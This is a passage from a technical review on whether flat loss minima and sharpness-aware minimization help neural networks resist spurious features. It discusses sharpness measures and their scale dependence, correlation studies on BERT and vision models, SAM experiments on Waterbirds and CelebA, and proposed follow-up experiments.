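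Whether a preferred feature is spurious depends on the task. Colour is spurious when the task is to recognize shapes but core when it is to recognize colours, and the loss surface around the colour solution is the same in both cases. The DSprites results therefore suggest that flat regions are associated with simple features, whether or not those features are spurious.

### Networks that differ only by random seed

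*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) offers a cleaner comparison because its networks share the same architecture and training data. It studied 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and the starting weights of the final layer. A common shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever both sentences contain the same words, which fails for "the dog scared the cat" and "the dog was scared by the cat".

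Juneja and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a small box around the weights, and found that it poorly predicted how much a network relied on word overlap. The box allows slightly larger changes to larger weights, but this correction is negligible for weights much smaller than 1, so the measure still depends on the scale of the weights.

The location of a network's weights predicted its behaviour better. The networks formed two clusters. The loss stayed low along the straight line between the weights of two networks in the same cluster, but rose along the line between networks in different clusters. On sentence pairs that break the word-overlap rule, average accuracy was 30.1% in one cluster and 9.6% in the other, although their accuracies on ordinary test data were 84.4% and 83.9%. Even the better cluster scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so both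 clusters relied on the shortcut, to different degrees. RoBERTa networks showed no clear clusters.

Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths of nearly constant loss between the two kinds of network. Networks along these paths did poorly on the pairs that break the rule. So training reached the better networks even though many networks with equally low loss relied on the shortcut, which is a problem for the argument from abundance.

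In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) found similar paths in image networks. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with a small box whose position revealed the class, and another on images without the box. The loss rose along the straight line between the two networks but stayed low along curved paths. Shortcut and core solutions can therefore belong to one connected low-loss region, and the sharpness at a single point in that region may not represent the sharpness of all solutions that use the same feature.

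Newer measures of volume avoid the dependence on scale. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes one, the local learning coefficient λ. If V(c) is the volume around a minimum in which the loss rises by at most c, then for small c

V(c) ~ c^λ

A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as c falls. For the earlier network that multiplies its input by w₁w₂, λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the trace is 50 times as large at the second point. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains how λ affects Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights. When two regions fit n examples about equally well, the one with the lower λ is more probable by a factor of about n raised to the difference in λ. With 10,000 examples, a λ lower by 1 makes a region about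 10,000 times as probable.

No published study seems to have compared this coefficient between shortcut and core solutions to the same task. The main evidence that shortcuts are flatter is still the plots from 2021 and 2022.

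## Whether measured sharpness predicts robustness across trained models

If flat minima protect against spurious correlations, flatter networks should make fewer errors than sharper ones trained on the same data once the spurious feature stops predicting the label. Researchers can test this on existing networks by comparing each network's sharpness with its error on such shifted data. The test requires a measure of sharpness that depends only on what the network computes, but the standard measures also depend on the scale of its weights.

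### Rescaling a network without changing it

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's outputs. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number *a* multiplies its output by *a*, so multiplying one layer's weights by *a* and dividing the next layer's weights by *a* cancel out.

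For example, suppose a network has one weight in each layer and computes v·ReLU(ux), with u = 2 and v = 3. For the input 1, its output is 6. If 6 is the correct answer and the loss is half the squared error, the sharpness, measured by the only nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian, is u² + v² = 13. Multiplying u by 100 and dividing v by 100 changes the weights to 200 and 0.03. The network still gives the same output for every input, but its sharpness is now about 40,000. Rescaling can raise the sharpness without limit, but the lowest it can reach is 12, when the two weights are equal.

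Larger networks have much more of this freedom. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) points out that each neuron in a hidden layer can have its own factor a, so a layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000 factors to choose. Networks without activation functions have the same problem. According to *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024), their sharpness can be arbitrarily high if one layer's weights are small enough.

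Sharpness in this sense can't by itself make a network generalize worse, since rescaling the layers can change the sharpness without changing the network's predictions. It could still be a useful predictor, because the layer scales that result from training aren't random.

### Measures that allow for scale

Kwon and colleagues introduced adaptive sharpness in 2021 to remove this dependence. It limits each weight's change to a proportion of that weight's size:

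max over ‖δ/|w|‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ) − L(w)

The division applies to each weight separately. For small ρ and Euclidean length, sharpness at a minimum of the loss is ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of a rescaled Hessian. The rescaling multiplies each entry Hᵢⱼ by |wᵢwⱼ|. An average-case version uses random changes to the weights instead of the worst one and depends on the trace of the same matrix.

Relative flatness, from Petzka and colleagues (2021), usually covers only the final layer. It multiplies curvature by the size of the weights:

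Σ ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ Tr(Hₛₜ)

Here wₛ is the vector of weights that produce the score for class s, Hₛₜ is the block of second derivatives for classes s and t, and the sum runs over all pairs of classes. Despite the name, a high value means a sharp minimum. Each measure has the same value for both versions of the example network.

| Weights (u, v) | Largest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue, rescaled Hessian | Relative flatness |
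|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 13 | 72 | 36 |
| (200, 0.03) | 40,000 | 72 | 36 |

Adaptive sharpness still depends somewhat on scale. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) note in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that it shrinks when a classifier that is already correct becomes more confident. Suppose a two-class linear classifier scores the correct class 5 points above the wrong one. Reducing all its weights by 10% raises the cross-entropy by 0.0043. Doubling the weights first makes the lead 10 points, and the same 10% reduction then raises the cross-entropy by only 0.00008, although the predicted class never changes. Dividing the scores for each image by their standard deviation, called logit normalization, can correct for this.

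Transformers have further symmetries. Their attention layers depend on the product of two weight matrices, and rotating both matrices in the same way leaves the product unchanged. Adaptive sharpness can still change under such a rotation, because it adjusts for the size of each weight separately and the rotation mixes the weights. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites an argument that a meaningful sharpness measure for transformers must account for these symmetries.

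### Fifty networks tested on a word-overlap shortcut

Andriushchenko and colleagues measured adaptive sharpness in several collections of networks. The most relevant one consists of 50 BERT networks trained on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts, and used three of its categories:

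- Lexical overlap: the second sentence contains only words from the first, as in the example of the dog and the cat.
- Subsequence: the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first. "The judge near the artist left" does not imply "the artist left".
- Constituent: the second sentence is a complete phrase within the first. "If the judge resigned, the lawyer celebrated" does not imply "the judge resigned".

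In every pair, the shortcut answer is "yes" and the correct answer is "no". The networks differed only in their random seed and seem to come from the same collection that Juneja and colleagues studied, so the two results are not independent. All had similar accuracy on ordinary MNLI data, but their error rates on lexical overlap ranged from about 45% to 95%. A useful measure of sharpness should help explain such a large difference.

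Andriushchenko and colleagues compared sharpness with error using Kendall's rank correlation τ, which is the share of pairs of networks in which the sharper one has the higher error, minus the share in which it has the lower error. If flat minima are more robust, τ should be positive. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried four versions of adaptive sharpness with three radii each. The table gives τ for the smallest radius in the worst-case versions and the middle radius in the average-case ones.

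| Adaptive sharpness | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, normalized | 0.04 | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.21 |
| Worst case, not normalized | 0.04 | −0.24 | −0.22 | −0.07 |
| Average case, normalized | −0.37 | −0.48 | −0.28 | 0.24 |
| Average case, not normalized | −0.34 | −0.58 | −0.39 | 0.16 |

If sharpness and error were unrelated, τ for 50 networks would fall between −0.19 and 0.19 about 95% of the time. Most of the worst-case values are in or near this range. The average-case values for lexical overlap are far below it, whereas the hypothesis predicts a positive τ. A τ of −0.58 means that the sharper network made fewer errors in 79% of pairs of networks. All 12 combinations of version and radius gave a negative τ for lexical overlap and for subsequence. For constituent pairs, the sign depended on whether the measure was worst-case or average-case.

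This is the most direct evidence on the question from a collection of trained networks, because the test targets a known shortcut and the training settings are identical. It counts against the idea that flatter networks rely less on the shortcut. It doesn't establish that sharper networks rely less on it, because the correct answer was always "no", and a network more inclined to answer "no" would score better even if it relied on word overlap just as much.

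### Shifted and corrupted images

The same study tested its image networks on broader shifts. Andriushchenko and colleagues used 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, 54 pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k, and 72 based on CLIP, which was pretrained on images and their captions. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds, so it comes closest to a test of spurious features. Each cell below gives τ for worst-case adaptive sharpness with logit normalization, then without it.

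| Networks | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.08 / −0.42 | 0.09 / −0.27 | −0.07 / −0.41 | 0.03 / −0.45 |
| From ImageNet-21k | −0.48 / −0.10 | −0.46 / −0.01 | −0.51 / −0.07 | −0.44 / −0.02 |
| From CLIP | 0.04 / 0.20 | −0.39 / −0.51 | −0.41 / −0.58 | −0.47 / −0.51 |

The result is clearest for the networks based on CLIP, where sharpness hardly predicts error on ordinary ImageNet images but the sharper networks do better on all three shifted datasets. The main exception in the study is average-case sharpness with normalization in the networks trained from scratch, for which τ was between 0.38 and 0.39 on ObjectNet. For the same networks, τ was −0.60 without normalization and at the smallest radius. Normalization can therefore reverse the conclusion even though it doesn't affect the predicted class.

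Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, kept those with at most 1% training error, and tested them on images with noise, blur and similar corruptions. For worst-case adaptive sharpness at the smallest radius, τ was 0.18 with normalization and −0.42 without it for the ResNets, and −0.23 with normalization and −0.63 without it for the transformers. These corruptions degrade the whole image and have no link to the label in training, so the results provide little evidence about shortcuts.

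### Learning rate as a common cause

If sharpness correlates with robustness across a collection of networks, it can help predict robustness within that collection. The correlation can't show that flatness causes robustness, because a training setting may affect both.

The learning rate is one such setting. Gradient descent with a lower learning rate can remain stable at sharper minima, and Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness also tends to be higher in networks trained this way. In networks fine-tuned from CLIP, a low learning rate also changes the pretrained features less, and those features are robust because CLIP learned them from a much larger dataset. The low learning rate therefore probably explains both the sharpness and the robustness of these networks. In networks trained from scratch, a high learning rate can improve generalization, which would produce the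 opposite correlation. Experiments that vary the learning rate can separate these effects better than a survey of existing networks.

The relationship between sharpness and test error also depends on data augmentation (random changes to the training images). Among ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with the same augmentation, flatter networks tended to have lower test error. The pattern disappeared when Andriushchenko and colleagues pooled networks with different augmentation, because augmentation changes both error and sharpness. Learning rate can't explain the HANS results, however, since those networks differed only in their random seeds.

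Even without confounding, the right sharpness measure may depend on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a linear model in which each input's coefficient is the product of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. With uncorrelated inputs and suitable scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the |βᵢ| and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|. A low sum is a good sign when only a few inputs matter, and a low maximum when many do.

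By the same formulas, neither measure can identify a core feature, because coefficients of (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same sharpness whichever input is spurious. Coefficients of (0.5, 0.5) leave the sum at 1 but halve the maximum, so by the worst-case measure a model that uses both inputs equally is flatter than one that uses only the core input.

### Better networks at sharper minima

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, controlled the comparison more tightly. They trained networks under six conditions: a baseline, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and data augmentation, each with and without SAM. All six conditions used the same ten seeds, so networks with the same seed had the same starting weights and data order.

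The table shows average results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy is the sum of the reported test accuracy and generalization gap. Calibration error measures how far the network's confidence is from its accuracy.

| Condition | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Calibration error | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 58.6% | 0.186 | 35 |
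| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 66.3% | 0.108 | 75 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 58.6% | 0.174 | 60 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 67.1% | 0.096 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 68.8% | 0.077 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 71.4% | 0.014 | 4,971 |

The baseline had the flattest minimum but was among the worst on every other measure. SAM, which is supposed to find flat minima, improved accuracy and calibration while roughly doubling relative flatness, a measure that is higher for sharper minima. Two other sharpness measures also rose. Weight decay alone increased sharpness without improving accuracy, so sharpness didn't produce the gains by itself.

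Some of the sharpness may reflect how well the networks fitted their training data. The baseline's training loss was about 0.0001, which corresponds to a probability of 99.99% for the correct label. Such confidence makes a network look flat, as in the two-class example, and Mason-Williams and colleagues do not report normalizing the scores. The augmented networks had not fitted all the training images. The same problem affects the paper's test of different values of SAM's radius ρ. At ρ = 0.25, relative flatness was 4,876 and test accuracy rose to 83.5%, but training accuracy was only about 93%. The comparison between the baseline and SAM at the usual ρ of 0.05 is cleaner, since both networks classified every training image correctly.

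The pattern also has exceptions. SAM with ρ = 0.0025 produced networks that were flatter and slightly more accurate than the baseline. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, SAM raised test accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and reduced both sharpness measures that Mason-Williams and colleagues could compute.

They suggest that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. In one experiment, small networks had to separate two circles of points, one inside the other. As the circles moved closer together, the networks became sharper but still classified every test point correctly. If this explanation is right, a network that uses a core feature could be sharper than one that uses a shortcut simply because the core feature requires a more precise boundary. Their image experiments tested corruptions but included no spurious feature.

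### Flatness scores as guarantees

Another possible use for a flatness score is to certify a single network. Relative flatness is expensive to compute, so some researchers use an upper bound for the final layer:

‖W‖² ‖h‖² (1 − ‖p‖²)

W contains the final layer's weights, h is the representation of the input, and p is the list of predicted probabilities. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that this bound can change when the predictions do not. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes every class's score by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two classes, h = 1, and weights of 0 and 0.69, the probabilities are one third and two thirds, and the bound is 0.21. Adding 10 to both weights leaves the probabilities the same but raises the bound to 95. Subtracting the average weight from each removes this ambiguity and gives the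 lowest possible value, 0.11. Mason-Williams and colleagues used the exact formula, which does not have this problem.

Walter and colleagues (2026) used the bound to calculate how far an input could move before its loss rose by more than a chosen amount. They left out the gradient on the grounds that it is zero at a minimum, but this is true only of the average gradient over the training set. The gradients for individual examples usually aren't zero. Opazo gives a case with three identical inputs, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0, whose gradients cancel. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss for label 1 by 0.0023, more than 210 times the rise the formula allows.

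The missing gradient term also matters in trained networks. When Opazo changed the representations of 2,048 images in each of five CIFAR-10 networks by 0.1% of their length, in the direction that raises the loss fastest, the gradient term was typically about 11 times as large as the curvature term. Opazo's corrected certificate includes the gradient and is valid, but it becomes loose as the changes grow. At 1% of the representation's length, the certified limit was typically 38 times the actual rise in loss. Replacing a bird's background is a much larger change than those for which these certificates are useful.

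Han and colleagues (2025) used the same bound as a training penalty to test whether flatness causes generalization. In 45 paired tests, Opazo found that such a penalty can push two networks with identical predictions in different directions. Such an experiment may therefore measure the effect of how the weights are written rather than of flatness.

### Correlations within and between optimizers

Some recent evidence supports a link between flatness and ordinary generalization. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10 with each of three optimizers: SGD; Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately; and Muon, which transforms the update for a whole weight matrix at once. They kept the learning rate constant and compared sharpness with the generalization gap, the difference between training and validation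 accuracy.

Among models trained with the same optimizer, adaptive sharpness correlated with the generalization gap (Pearson's r of 0.45 to 0.69), accounting for about 20% to 48% of its variation. Ordinary sharpness correlated less strongly, at 0.27 to 0.49. The relationship did not hold across optimizers. Muon's adaptive sharpness averaged 0.82, against 2.06 for SGD and 1.93 for Adam, but its generalization gap was not correspondingly smaller. Čović and colleagues suggest that adaptive sharpness still depends partly on how each optimizer arranges the weights.

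When the learning rate decreased during training, as it usually does in practice, the correlation disappeared. All three optimizers reached higher accuracy. Muon now had the sharpest minima, at 0.71 against 0.56 for Adam and 0.32 for SGD, but also the highest accuracy, at 94% against 92% for the other two. Flatness therefore predicted the gap only in the setting where the networks were less accurate. Čović and colleagues did not test shifted data, so even the positive result concerns only generalization to the same distribution.

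### The missing comparison with worst-group accuracy

None of these studies compares sharpness with worst-group accuracy, and published comparisons of the two are hard to find. Research on group robustness has looked more at what the representation contains. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) trained networks on coloured digits and found that worst-group accuracy fell as the link between colour and label grew stronger. The drop was especially large when the representation held more information about the colour than about the label, even if it still held a lot about the label.

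A comparable test of flatness would involve training many networks on Waterbirds with identical settings but different seeds, then checking whether the flatter ones have higher worst-group accuracy. This would avoid the confounding by learning rate in the CLIP results. It would also avoid the weakness of the HANS test, because the groups in Waterbirds include both labels.

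## Experiments with sharpness-aware minimization

Researchers can test whether flatness causes robustness by changing the training method instead of comparing existing networks. One such method is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which is designed to find flat minima. Springer and colleagues tested SAM on data with spurious features and found that it improves the features a network encodes. However, their explanation for this improvement does not involve flatness, and a network that encodes features better does not necessarily make more robust predictions.

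### Probing networks trained with SGD and SAM

Springer and colleagues used four image datasets with two labelled features each: Waterbirds, CelebA, CIFAR-MNIST and FMNIST-MNIST. CIFAR-MNIST joins a photograph of an airplane or a car to a handwritten zero or one, and the object and digit always match in training. FMNIST-MNIST joins pictures of clothing to digits and has five classes.

They started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet for Waterbirds and CelebA, and trained a small network from scratch for CIFAR-MNIST. They tuned the learning rate for both methods and the radius ρ for SAM, trained each network with four random seeds, and measured the probing error for each feature. The "hard" feature is the one of the two with the higher probing error after training with SGD. The table gives average probing errors in per cent.

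| Dataset | Feature | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour (easy) | 10.9 | 8.7 |
| | Gender (hard) | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| Waterbirds | Bird type (easy) | 11.7 | 7.8 |
| | Background (hard) | 21.8 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Digit (easy) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | Photograph (hard) | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| FMNIST-MNIST | Digit (easy) | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| | Clothing (hard) | 11.6 | 10.5 |

SAM lowered every error except the one that was already close to zero. The clearest improvement was for gender in CelebA, where the error fell by 5.8 percentage points and the standard deviation across seeds was about 1. The improvements for background and clothing are less certain, because they are not much larger than the variation between seeds.

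Springer and colleagues describe the effect as balanced learning, but the table only partly supports this. The gap between the two features narrowed on CelebA (from 10.0 to 6.4 points) and CIFAR-MNIST (from 12.6 to 10.1), but it widened on Waterbirds (from 10.1 to 11.9) and FMNIST-MNIST (from 5.8 to 10.2). SAM improved both features in most cases, but it did not consistently favour the harder one.

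They also tested SAM on three DomainBed datasets. They trained each network on all domains but one, then retrained its final layer on labelled images from the remaining domain. SAM gave higher accuracy on all three datasets. On OfficeHome, accuracy rose from 68.7% to 70.9% for art and from 71.6% to 74.5% for clip art. On VLCS, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points. This test is easier than the usual DomainBed one, and like most DomainBed results, the gains provide little evidence about spurious features.

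### A line and a spiral

Springer and colleagues built a small artificial task to find out why SAM improves features. Each input has four coordinates. The first two place a point on a straight line, with one half of the line for each label. The other two place a point on one of two spiral arms, one for each label. Either feature alone determines the label, but the spiral is harder to learn.

The network processes the two features separately, producing one number for each, Φ_easy and Φ_hard. Its final layer combines them:

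f(x) = v_easy Φ_easy(x) + v_hard Φ_hard(x)

The network predicts the label y, which is +1 or −1, from the sign of f(x). Because the features stay separate, how often the sign of Φ_hard alone matches y measures how well the network has learned the spiral. With SGD, the network predicted the labels perfectly but learned the spiral poorly.

The researchers compared SGD with a simplified SAM whose uphill step changes only v_easy and v_hard, though the update that follows still changes all the weights. The network learned the spiral better as they increased ρ.

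The reason lies in the uphill step. With one example per batch, it changes the two final weights to

ṽ = v − ρyΦ(x)/‖Φ(x)‖

where v and Φ(x) each stand for a pair of numbers. If a feature strongly supports the correct label, yΦ is large and the feature's weight falls a lot. If the network has barely learned a feature, its weight hardly changes, or even rises when the feature points to the wrong label. The step therefore shrinks the easy feature's weight relative to the hard one's.

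This matters because the final weights appear twice in the gradient for the earlier layers:

∇L = −y · p · g

p = σ(−y f(x))

g = v_easy ∇Φ_easy(x) + v_hard ∇Φ_hard(x)

Here σ is the logistic function, so p is the probability the network assigns to the wrong label. This probability determines how much the example counts in the update, and g determines how strongly the update trains each feature. SAM computes both p and g with the changed weights.

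For example, suppose both final weights are 1, and the uphill step on a batch lowers the easy feature's weight to 0.5 and the hard feature's to 0.9. The table shows how much each of three examples counts before and after the step.

| yΦ_easy | yΦ_hard | p with SGD | p with SAM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.0067 | 0.052 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.0067 | 0.016 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 1.2 |

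With SGD, the last example counts 40 times as much as the first in the update, but with SAM only about six times. The first example gains the most weight because the network classifies it mainly by the easy feature, so the network can still learn the hard feature from it.

The change in g also helps the hard feature. SGD weights the two features' gradients equally, but SAM gives the hard feature's gradient 1.8 times the weight of the easy one's. In the experiment, SAM's uphill step lowered the easy feature's weight and raised the hard one's.

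### Isolating the two effects

Springer and colleagues tested each effect by training with SGD and manually setting the ratio of v_hard to v_easy in part of the gradient. When they changed the ratio only in p, the network learned the spiral better. Changing it only in g gave a similar improvement, and changing it in both matched the simplified SAM. The two effects therefore account for the full benefit in this task.

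The benefit persisted when the researchers added several kinds of noise to the features, but it declined when they used very large batches.

They could only partly confirm the explanation on real images. On CelebA and Waterbirds, SAM's uphill step did weight the examples more evenly. It also gave more weight to examples where the harder feature, as measured by a probe, predicted the label poorly. They could not check the effect on g, because ordinary SAM changes the weights in every layer and real networks don't keep features separate.

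Springer and colleagues attribute SAM's benefit to how it changes the path of training rather than to flatness. The experiment with hand-set ratios supports this explanation, because it produced the same benefit without an uphill step. But they report no measurements of sharpness, so the networks trained this way might also have reached flatter minima. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn the spiral without a method designed to find flat minima, but not that the flatness of the final weights is irrelevant.

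### Encoding a feature and relying on it

A network can encode a feature without using it. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, b for the bird and s for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. One network's final layer computes 3b + s and another's computes b + 3s. The probing error is zero for both features in both networks. The sign of the first network's output always matches the bird, so its worst-group accuracy is 100%, while the sign of the second's always matches the background, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

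Springer and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only how well the representation captures each feature and do not classify any feature as spurious. In CelebA and Waterbirds, however, the harder feature is the spurious one, so SAM's clearest improvement was in encoding gender, a spurious feature. The same effect would be more useful in CIFAR-MNIST if the photograph were the core feature and the digit the spurious one.

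A high probing error also doesn't show that a feature is complex. The CelebA networks learned to predict hair colour and the Waterbirds networks learned to predict bird type, so training did less to make them encode gender and background. The probing error might be lower if these features were the training labels.

Better encoding of both features could change a network's reliance in either direction. The log-odds calculation from the example with blurry birds gives a rough estimate for Waterbirds, assuming that the two probes make independent errors in predicting the label. With SGD, the bird probe predicts the label correctly 88.3% of the time, and the background probe does so 75.4% of the time, after allowing for both its errors and mismatched backgrounds. The best combined prediction then gives the bird 1.8 times as much weight as the background. With SAM, the ratio is 2.0, a slight shift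 towards the core feature. On CelebA, the balance could shift the other way, because the encoding of gender improved more than that of hair colour. Real networks may not combine features in this way, so determining how SAM affects their reliance requires testing their predictions directly.

The benefit is more certain if someone retrains the final layer on balanced data, since Springer and colleagues train their probes the same way. A Waterbirds network retrained this way would misclassify 7.8% of birds after SAM and 11.7% after SGD, averaged over the four groups. But balancing the data requires images labeled for both bird and background.

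### Worst-group accuracy without retraining

In *Achieving Distributional Robustness with Group-Wise Flat Minima*, Ji, Moon and colleagues (2025) directly compared worst-group accuracy, using ordinary SAM as a baseline for their own method, which requires group labels. For every dataset, they trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 three times with each method and set ρ to 0.05.

In their version of Colored MNIST, the task is to predict whether a digit is below 5, and the colour matches the label in 90%, 95% or 99% of training images. UTKFace and FairFace contain photographs of faces labelled by gender, and the groups also differ by age in UTKFace and by race in FairFace. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations.

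| Dataset | Standard training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 77.1 ± 2.4 | 78.5 ± 1.0 |
| CelebA | 46.5 ± 3.1 | 50.2 ± 5.8 |
| UTKFace | 75.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 ± 0.4 |
| FairFace | 93.0 ± 0.3 | 93.2 ± 0.4 |
| Colored MNIST, 90% | 92.4 ± 1.5 | 91.0 ± 1.4 |
| Colored MNIST, 95% | 86.4 ± 2.1 | 86.0 ± 2.2 |
| Colored MNIST, 99% | 41.8 ± 1.3 | 38.0 ± 0.9 |

SAM did slightly better on the photographs and slightly worse on the digits. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The exception was Colored MNIST with a 99% match, where SAM reduced worst-group accuracy by 3.8 points.

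SAM did not make the network's predictions more robust, which is a problem for the idea that balanced learning makes networks robust. Colour is a simpler feature than the digit, so SAM should have helped the network learn the digit, which is the core feature. It may have done so, but Ji and colleagues did not probe the representations to check.

Results for two variants of SAM were also mixed. Adaptive SAM, which scales the uphill step to the size of the weights, raised average accuracy on Waterbirds from 89.2% to 93.6% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.1% to 63.2%. The other variant, GSAM, is designed to also reduce the difference between the loss at the current weights and the loss after the uphill step. It raised worst-group accuracy to 78.0% on UTKFace but lowered it to 75.4% on Waterbirds.

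There are two reasons to treat these numbers with caution. First, Ji and colleagues used the same ρ and learning rate everywhere, while Springer and colleagues tuned both. Second, the training setup seems to matter more than SAM. Sagawa and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% on Waterbirds with standard training, 17 points below the baseline here, whereas SAM changed worst-group accuracy by 1.4 points.

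Some of the reported results are also inconsistent. For SAM on Waterbirds, Ji and colleagues report an equal-opportunity gap of 0.41. Under the usual definition, accuracy on one type of bird would then differ by 41 percentage points between backgrounds. Such a gap is impossible if accuracy is at least 78.5% in every group.

The results also do not isolate the effect of flatness. Ji and colleagues plotted the loss surface for Colored MNIST with a 99% match and concluded that SAM had not found a flat region there. If they are right, the drop in worst-group accuracy is a failure of SAM and does not show that flat minima are less robust.

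Retraining the final layer on balanced data gave a larger difference in SAM's favour. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 92.8% after SAM and 89.5% after standard training. This fits Springer and colleagues' finding that SAM improves the encoding of bird type. The two studies suggest that SAM can produce better features for a robust classifier, but that the final layer trained with SAM makes little use of the improvement.

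### Whether SAM favours simple features

Springer and colleagues conclude that SAM counteracts simplicity bias, while Chang and Khanna conclude from their stability analysis that SAM amplifies it. Chang and Khanna nevertheless cite Springer and colleagues' study among those that support them. The two studies conflict partly because they define simplicity differently and use different kinds of data.

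| Study | What counts as simple | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and Khanna | A solution that uses few input bits | Two bits determine the label and the rest are irrelevant |
| Springer and colleagues | A feature with a low probing error after SGD | Two features each predict the label |
| *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias* | A feature that the network learns quickly | Two features, with the faster one missing from some examples |
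| *Data Distribution as a Lever* | An input direction with high variance | Every direction helps to determine the answer |

A method could favour simple solutions in Chang and Khanna's sense and still learn both features in Springer and colleagues' sense, by discarding irrelevant bits and keeping everything that predicts the label. The finding that SAM lowers feature rank is consistent with this, because a representation with one component for the bird and one for the background has a rank of only two but encodes both features perfectly.

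The conclusions would conflict if two features each predicted the label and the network needed only one. The solution with fewer inputs would drop one, while balanced learning would keep both. Chang and Khanna's theorem does not cover this case.

The theorems that favour balanced learning have limits too. In *Data Distribution as a Lever*, the weight v for a feature with variance s grows roughly as follows at the start of training, apart from a common time scale:

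Gradient descent: dv/dt = s²v²

SAM: dv/dt = s²v² − (2ρ/√3)s²v

The extra term slows the learning of every feature. Consider an example with two features that have variances of 4 and 1, a starting weight of 0.1 and ρ = 0.043, where each weight grows until it reaches its final value, s^(−1/3) for long inputs. SAM lengthens the learning time by 45% for the stronger feature and 42% for the weaker one, so it reduces simplicity bias only slightly in this example. The weaker feature takes 17.1 times as long to learn as the stronger one under gradient descent and 16.8 times as long under SAM.

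Researchers could test the opposing predictions on the same data by training networks on stacked digits and photographs, with SGD and with SAM at several values of ρ. They could then measure the feature rank, the probing error for each half of the image, and how much accuracy falls when they swap either half at random. If SAM amplifies simplicity bias, a larger ρ should make the photograph harder to decode from the features and the predictions more dependent on the digit. The probing errors on CIFAR-MNIST are already evidence against the first effect, since SAM made the photograph easier to decode. The swap test would show whether the network also used the photograph to make its predictions.

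### Separating flatness from the training path

SAM changes both the path of training and the minimum that training reaches. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by training image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with SGD and switching to SAM near the end. The networks had the same starting weights and batch order, so their paths were identical until the switch.

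Zhou and colleagues found that switching from SGD to SAM for the last few passes through the data gave nearly the same test error as using SAM throughout training. On CIFAR-10, one to five passes were enough for one of the networks. The largest Hessian eigenvalue also fell to about the same level as with SAM throughout. Using SAM only early in training had little effect on the test error or the eigenvalue. To explain why a few late passes are enough, they use a simplified model in which SAM quickly leaves the minimum found by SGD and settles at a flatter one in the same valley.

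These datasets contain no planted spurious features, but the same method could test whether flatness matters for robustness. Researchers could train networks on Waterbirds with SGD throughout, SAM throughout, SAM only at the end and SAM only at the start, then compare their sharpness, probing errors and worst-group accuracy. A network trained with SAM only at the end should reach a minimum about as flat as one trained with SAM throughout, even though it followed the same path as SGD for most of training. If it were no more robust than the SGD network, flatness alone would not be enough to make a network robust.

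If a model trained with sharpness-aware minimization were more robust, the cause could be flatness or the change in how much each example counts during the final passes. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by reweighting the examples in the same way under SGD and measuring whether the resulting minimum is flatter.

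## Experiments with learning rate, batch size and optimizer

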